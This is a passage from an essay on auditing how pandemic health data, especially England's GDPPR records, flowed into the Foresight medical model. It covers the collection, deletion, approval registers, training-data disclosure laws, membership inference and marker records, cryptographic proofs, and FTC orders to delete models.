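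The limits that restrained governments applied to particular datasets, such as the Australian laws on COVIDSafe and SafeWA and the COVID-19 Directions on GDPPR. The Directions were stricter than the GDPR, so they gave doctors grounds to challenge Foresight that the general law would not have provided. The Directions are easier to change than the Australian limits, which would take an act of parliament to change.

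## Auditing data from collection to trained model

A legal limit on a dataset protects people only if someone can later check whether its holders followed it. To check the COVID-19 limit on GDPPR, an auditor could trace one entry, Anna Reid's positive test of 9 April 2020, through collection, storage, approval of a new use, training, and release of the trained model. Foresight is the obvious model to check. If its team could open the records of 57 million people and trained on those of 51 million, there is about a 90% chance that Reid's were included.

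### Collection

The auditor first needs to know who collected the entry, when, under which legal instrument, and what Reid could have read about it at the time. All of this information exists for GDPPR, and the 2020 Directions and the notice to practices are public. The auditor could test the opt-out by checking that the collection holds nothing on patients who registered a Type 1 objection before May 2020.

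Few pandemic collections left such good evidence. For SafeWA, an auditor would find a press release and a privacy policy that contradicted each other about police access. The auditor also needs dated copies of web pages, because pages change. The organisations behind Foresight, for example, edited theirs after the outcry.

GDPPR's weakness is that its limit applies to the dataset but isn't recorded on individual entries. A positive test looks the same whether it came from a GP's system or from a laboratory feed with different rules. Foresight's developers merged eight datasets and, according to their slides, marked the year and the patient's age but not the source of each event. When Reid's test reached the model, nothing attached to it would have shown that it was for COVID-19 purposes only.

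### Storage, and proof of deletion

At the second checkpoint the auditor needs a list of every copy, a log of who opened them and, where the holder promised to delete the data, proof that it did. GDPPR is still running, so deletion has not come up, but a list of copies would already be hard to draw up because the auditor would have to piece it together from separate documents. GDPPR records have reached NHS England's secure data environment and the UK LLC research database in Bristol, and the vaccination dashboard on the Federated Data Platform uses ethnicity data from those records.

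Deletion is harder to prove than storage, because an empty folder doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. *Wuxi city destroys COVID-related data to protect privacy* (Cang, 2023) reports that on 2 March 2023 the Chinese city destroyed a billion items of COVID-19 data, about 130 for each of its 7.5 million residents. They included test results and data from tracing people at risk. China Daily adds that the city invited outside auditors and notaries to take part, to guarantee that nobody could restore the data.

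Inviting witnesses is better than only announcing a deletion, but witnesses can confirm only the erasure they watch. CNN could not verify the destruction, and it noted that in 2022 someone had offered for sale a database that apparently held details of up to a billion Chinese citizens and had sat unsecured online for more than a year. The ceremony would not have erased any copy of Wuxi's data that had leaked earlier in the same way. According to the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*, Guangdong province said it had deleted its health code data, while some other regions planned to keep theirs for digital government projects.

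Australia produced the best evidence that data collected in the pandemic was deleted. The health minister ended the collection of data from the COVIDSafe app from 16 August 2022, and the Department of Health and Aged Care announced in *End of the COVIDSafe data period* that it had deleted all the data in the national store. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), then checked whether the department had complied with the statute behind the app. Its *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* tested whether the department had stopped collecting data and withdrawn the app, deleted the data as soon as practicable, and told the minister, the regulator and users. The OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* concluded that the department had stopped collecting data and had deleted everything in the store.

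The finding covers only the national store, not the data that Australian intelligence agencies had incidentally collected by 2020. An earlier check, the OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 4*, found a high privacy risk in how the department handled individual deletion requests, because nothing stopped staff from using registration details that they could not delete at once. The regulator found that fault because it inspected the system while it was still running, which an auditor brought in only for the final erasure cannot do.

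In England, an organisation that has finished with NHS data must send NHS England a signed certificate confirming that the data has been destroyed. NHS England found that the Home Office had not sent one after one of its contractors destroyed data in June 2024, though the department later supplied the evidence. NHS England's *Post Audit Review* (2026) records that the University of Manchester now has a process for keeping its certificates. A certificate is weaker evidence than the Australian inspection, because the organisation that held the data writes it.

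### Approval: registers of data uses

To check an approval, the auditor needs a dated decision, the name of the body that made it, the list of datasets and the reason the new use fits the original purpose. NHS England publishes much of this in its data uses register, which the campaign group medConfidential reformats for easier reading as the *NHS Digital Data Release Register*. One entry covers a University of Bristol trial of a treatment for chronic back pain. It lists the legal basis, the two controllers, three hospital datasets, an agreement running from March 2026 to March 2029 and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. It also shows that the national opt-out did not apply, because the patients had consented.

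Someone looking for Foresight in the register would have learned almost nothing. medConfidential says the register had one line from 2020 for the whole research programme on COVID-19 and heart disease, which did not describe Foresight, a model begun in 2023. The group explains that an entry for work in the secure environment is added only when the contract changes materially, so a new project under an old agreement is not recorded. It also searched the minutes of 18 meetings that mention the agreement and found no reference to the model.

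In June 2025, NHS England recorded that its advisers had reviewed the last eight projects under that agreement using "a curated set of documentation", and that none of the eight papers made clear which datasets the researchers would use. The advisers still supported a study that aimed to improve models for predicting stroke and dementia, but they told the team to concentrate on COVID-19 and asked whether the model had a commercial side. If Reid's test went into that study, the auditor could find out who had supported the study, but could not tell from the paper which of Reid's records it used.

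### Approval: what a sharing audit checks

NHS England audits some of the commitments organisations make when they are approved to use data. Its *Data Sharing Audits* explains that a team checks an organisation's practices against its contract and data-sharing agreement, classifies each failing and publishes a report with an overall risk rating. NHS England can suspend access or, after a significant breach, require the organisation to destroy the data. It weighs any penalty against the harm to patient care.

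In May 2026 the team spent four days auditing a University of Oxford unit that runs a national collection of bowel cancer data and may pass it on to other organisations. The audit, held by video call, covered how the unit moved and used the data and how it managed the work. NHS England (2026) reported five breaches of the agreement. Somebody had processed data outside the UK without telling NHS England, a breach the unit corrected during the audit. The unit did not audit the organisations it passed data to, publish a register of them or hold them to the required training, and it had no single record of what it did with the data. Its committee's minutes also gave little detail on why it approved each recipient. The team rated the risk as medium.

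These findings are useful, and several concern records that an auditor of Foresight would want from the heart disease consortium. The audit is weaker on whether the unit used the data only for the agreed purpose, because the report states only that the unit "confirmed" this. NHS England (2026) used almost the same sentence in its January audit of a Cambridge study of heartburn, which it rated low risk. The reports list exceptions, so the auditors may have checked more than they wrote down, but a reader cannot tell. The audits also examine only a sample of an organisation's work.

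Organisations must tell NHS England at once about a breach. *NHS* (Merron, 2026), a health minister's written answer to the House of Lords, lists no reported breaches from March to December 2023, three in 2024, five in 2025 and two in 2026 by March. Some organisations may not have known they had to report breaches, as NHS England found that UK Biobank's own procedures did not mention the duty.

Such audits mostly look at organisations that hold NHS data on their own premises. Foresight's researchers worked on NHS England's systems, so the evidence of what they did is in NHS England's logs. An auditor with those logs could see which tables the training code read and determine whether the team used 51 or 57 million people's records. That auditor should not work for NHS England, because its approval process also needs examining.

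### Training: what developers have to disclose

The training checkpoint needs a list of what went into the model, where each part came from and what its collectors had promised. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, modelled on those for electronic components. It answers standard questions, including why someone created the dataset, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented and which uses to avoid. Datasheets are voluntary, and a dataset's purpose can differ from the purpose for which its data were collected. The maker of a Frankenstein collection of chest scans could truthfully give its purpose as "to train COVID-19 detectors" even if it included X-rays that hospitals took to treat children with pneumonia.

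Two laws now require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, the summary should list the main kinds of source, the large public datasets used and the websites that supplied the most text, and describe private data in general terms. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI offered to Californians. Its summaries must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information, when the data were collected and how the datasets serve the system's purpose.

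| Disclosure | Who must make it | Does it give the original purpose of collection? |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Nobody | It asks why the dataset was created, which may be different |
| EU training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | No |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | No, only how the data serves the AI system |

Suppose a company trained a chatbot on Western Australia's check-in records. In its EU summary, the company might mention private data from a public body. On its Californian page, it would name the data's owner, give the collection dates and state that the data was personal. A reader who noticed a health department and dates starting in November 2020 could guess that the records came from contact tracing, but the company could comply with both laws without stating that they were for contact tracing only. The AI Act does require developers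 of high-risk systems to account for the original purpose of data collection, but not before December 2027.

Neither law would have covered Foresight, even if it had been built in Europe or California, because nobody offers it to the public. It is also too small to be a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, which set an indicative threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations for training. The eight chips that trained it for four days, each doing at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could have done about 2.8 × 10²¹, less than 3% of the threshold.

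### Testing whether one record was in the training set

If the paperwork is missing, an auditor can test the model. A membership inference test relies on a model's tendency to predict its own training data slightly better than other data. The auditor gives the model Reid's sequence, measures the probability it assigns to each event, and flags the sequence as likely training data if the model predicts it better than expected. The strongest version, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without, to estimate how well a model would predict the record in each case.

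Suppose a test flags 5% of the records that were in a model's training set and 0.1% of those that were not. An auditor runs it on 100,000 records, 1,000 of which (1%) were in the set. The test correctly flags 50 of those 1,000 and misses the other 950. It also wrongly flags 99 of the remaining 99,000, so only about a third of its 149 flags are correct. That share depends heavily on what fraction of the tested records were in the training set.

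| Share of records that were in the set | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 9 in 10 | 4,500 | 10 | 99.8% |

The last row roughly matches Foresight's situation. An alarm for Reid would almost certainly be correct, but an auditor who knew only that she had a GP in England would already have been 90% sure that her data was used in training. The test is least reliable for a leaked or secretly copied dataset, which a developer might have used only in part or not at all.

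Real tests on large models are often weaker than this. Jamie Hayes and colleagues reported in 2025 that even strong attacks on language models with up to a billion weights generally scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that such attacks cannot prove a model was trained on your data. To treat a positive result as proof, the auditor has to know the false alarm rate, which means knowing how the same model would have responded to Reid's record if it had not been trained on it. Nobody can observe that for a finished model. Auditors substitute records that cannot have been in the training data, usually newer ones, but these differ in other ways. A patient's record from 2025 may contain drugs that did not exist in 2020, so the test may end up detecting the record's date instead of whether it was used in training.

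Testing thousands of records together can give stronger evidence of whether a developer trained on a dataset. If a developer had trained on all of GDPPR, the test above would raise about 500 alarms on 10,000 of its records, compared with about ten if the developer had never used it. That difference would be strong evidence that the developer used GDPPR, though not that it used Reid's record. This also depends on the false alarm rate, because a badly chosen comparison group could raise the count for an unused dataset from ten towards 500.

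### Marker records

Planted markers let an auditor calculate the false alarm rate, because the auditor picks the markers at random. For example, NHS England could have invented 1,000 patients in 2020 with random, medically meaningless histories, added one of them, chosen by lot, to GDPPR and kept the other 999 secret. If a suspect model later assigned the planted patient's record a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 1,000. Getting the same result with more batches would quickly make luck a very unlikely explanation.

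The method works only if the model memorises the markers. In 2024 Matthieu Meeus and colleagues hid invented sentences in the training text of a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They could detect long sentences repeated many times, with a score of 0.75, but not shorter or less frequently repeated ones. In 2025 Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues used a method that does not rely on repetition, altering training text so that a model learned a secret answer to a secret prompt even though the text contained neither. Changing less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough, and the odds of a chance match were below one in 10⁵⁵.

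For health records, the closest test is the random A or B labels that Stibbe and colleagues used. An auditor can infer almost nothing about any one patient from their model's score of 0.549. But with 10,000 labelled patients, chance alone would almost always produce a score within about 0.01 of 0.5. Labels like these could therefore show that a developer had trained on a dataset even when the model had barely memorised anyone in it.

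Markers have drawbacks. Invented patients could mislead a researcher studying rare diseases, but telling researchers how to recognise them would also help a dishonest developer remove them. Invented patients are dangerous in data used for patient care. medConfidential notes that the health service also used GDPPR to run vaccinations, and an invented patient might have been sent an invitation. Above all, somebody has to plant the markers before the data leaves. NHS England has not announced putting any into GDPPR.

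### Cryptographic proofs of training data

A developer can go further and prove what the training set was. The developer first commits to a dataset by running it through a hash function and publishing the result before training. The result is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single entry. In 2023 Dami Choi and colleagues proposed that developers also save the model's weights at intervals, so that a verifier with the data could repeat some stretches of the training and check that they lead from one saved version to the next.

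The verifier in that scheme has to see the data, which is awkward for medical records. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it lets the verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its inputs. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for neural network training, at about 15 minutes of computing for each training step of a model with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and Foresight is 24 times larger than that model. In 2025 Mina Namazi and colleagues presented ZKPROV, a faster method aimed at regulated fields such as health care. It ties a language model to a dataset that an authority has signed, but it doesn't prove every training step, so its guarantee is weaker.

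Auditing Foresight requires hardly any of this. NHS England holds the data, the code and the chips, and the original training took four days, so an independent auditor could repeat the whole run inside the secure environment. That would require keeping the exact training data, which the advisers did not expect to stay readily available.

Even a perfect proof that a model was trained on a particular file would not establish where the file's contents came from. The file could contain synthetic histories generated by another model that had learned from restricted records. The hash of GDPPR also does not show what the health secretary promised about the data. To record that, the authority that signs the dataset would have to sign a statement of its purpose too.

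### Release of the model

Before a model leaves a controlled environment, the auditor needs a fingerprint of the exact weights, the results of memorisation tests, and a list of recipients with the uses each has agreed to. Checking becomes much harder once the model has left. OPERA's weights, for example, are free to download, so nobody can list who has them.

Foresight never reached this checkpoint. In 2025 medConfidential understood that the model was in a locked folder inside the environment, and complained that the team had not worked out how to show that the weights held no personal data. NHS staff would have struggled to judge this by looking. They check results such as tables for small counts that might identify someone, but the model's 243 million weights are about a gigabyte of numbers that mean nothing individually.

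medConfidential argued in 2026 that such a model should not leave at all. Researchers could test it inside and take out only what they had learned, in the form of a finding that doctors can question, such as which patients do better on dexamethasone. This would make release easy to audit, and for a research project it seems right. It would not suit a forecaster that is meant to score each new patient, because a GP needs an answer about the person in the room.

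### Orders to delete a model

If an audit finds misuse, the strongest remedy is to destroy the model. The FTC in the United States has the longest record of ordering this. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used some of its users' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models, along with the photographs of users who had closed their accounts. Similar settlements followed with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) over a children's diet app, the learning platform Edmodo, Amazon's Ring doorbell business and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

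FTC orders normally last 20 years, so these should still bind the companies. But in July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI. That December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. The Rytr order had not required the company to delete a model, but the same review could reach orders that did. No court has decided whether the FTC can impose deletion on a company that fights it, because Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself and the others settled.

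Verification depends mainly on the company's own statement. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and then had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency can demand documents later, and violations can cost more than $50,000 each. The order did not require an outside expert to look for remaining copies or to test the company's next model for traces of the old one.

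The orders have also often come too late to matter. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt when its order came, and Edmodo had closed its American service. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used none of the app's photographs. Such companies lose little, but the threat of an order may still make others more careful about what they train on.

England could more easily enforce deletion of Foresight, because the only known copy is on NHS England's own system. It is less clear whether it could do so for models held elsewhere. NHS England's published penalties for recipients of its data are suspension of access and destruction of "the data provided", with no mention of models trained on it. One sentence in an agreement could close that gap. Any deletion order, American or British, also depends on someone knowing which models were trained on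 the data.

### The cost of writing the purpose down

Recording the purpose of each entry at collection would have taken little storage. A two-byte code can distinguish 65,536 legal instruments. Adding one to each of the 13 billion events in the largest published count of Foresight's data would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. One code would have stood for the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, and a change such as the Directions of February 2026 would have added a second code instead of overwriting the first.

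Reconstructing purposes afterwards takes people's time. In June 2025 six advisers reviewed eight projects and disagreed about several. At eight per meeting, the more than 100 earlier projects under the same agreement would need about 13 further meetings. Some of the information a later audit needs may also be gone. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to train language models. On the popular sites that host them, over 70% of licences were missing and at least half of those listed were wrong. Promises about how data will be used are harder to trace than licences, because a licence's owner wants people to see it.

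A code would exclude almost nothing if officials chose a purpose as vague as "health research". Developers would also have to carry the codes through each merger of datasets, and Foresight's method of turning records into sequences would have dropped them unless the team had chosen to keep them. A code could not have settled the main dispute either, since the consortium and its critics both knew that the data was for COVID-19 purposes but disagreed about whether Foresight was one.

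The code would have been more useful to later users. If a hospital were offered Foresight's weights in 2030 to predict heart attacks, it could see from the training file that every event from GDPPR was limited to COVID-19 purposes, and ask whether a later Direction had lifted that limit. Without the codes, it would have to start with the minutes of 18 meetings, as medConfidential did.
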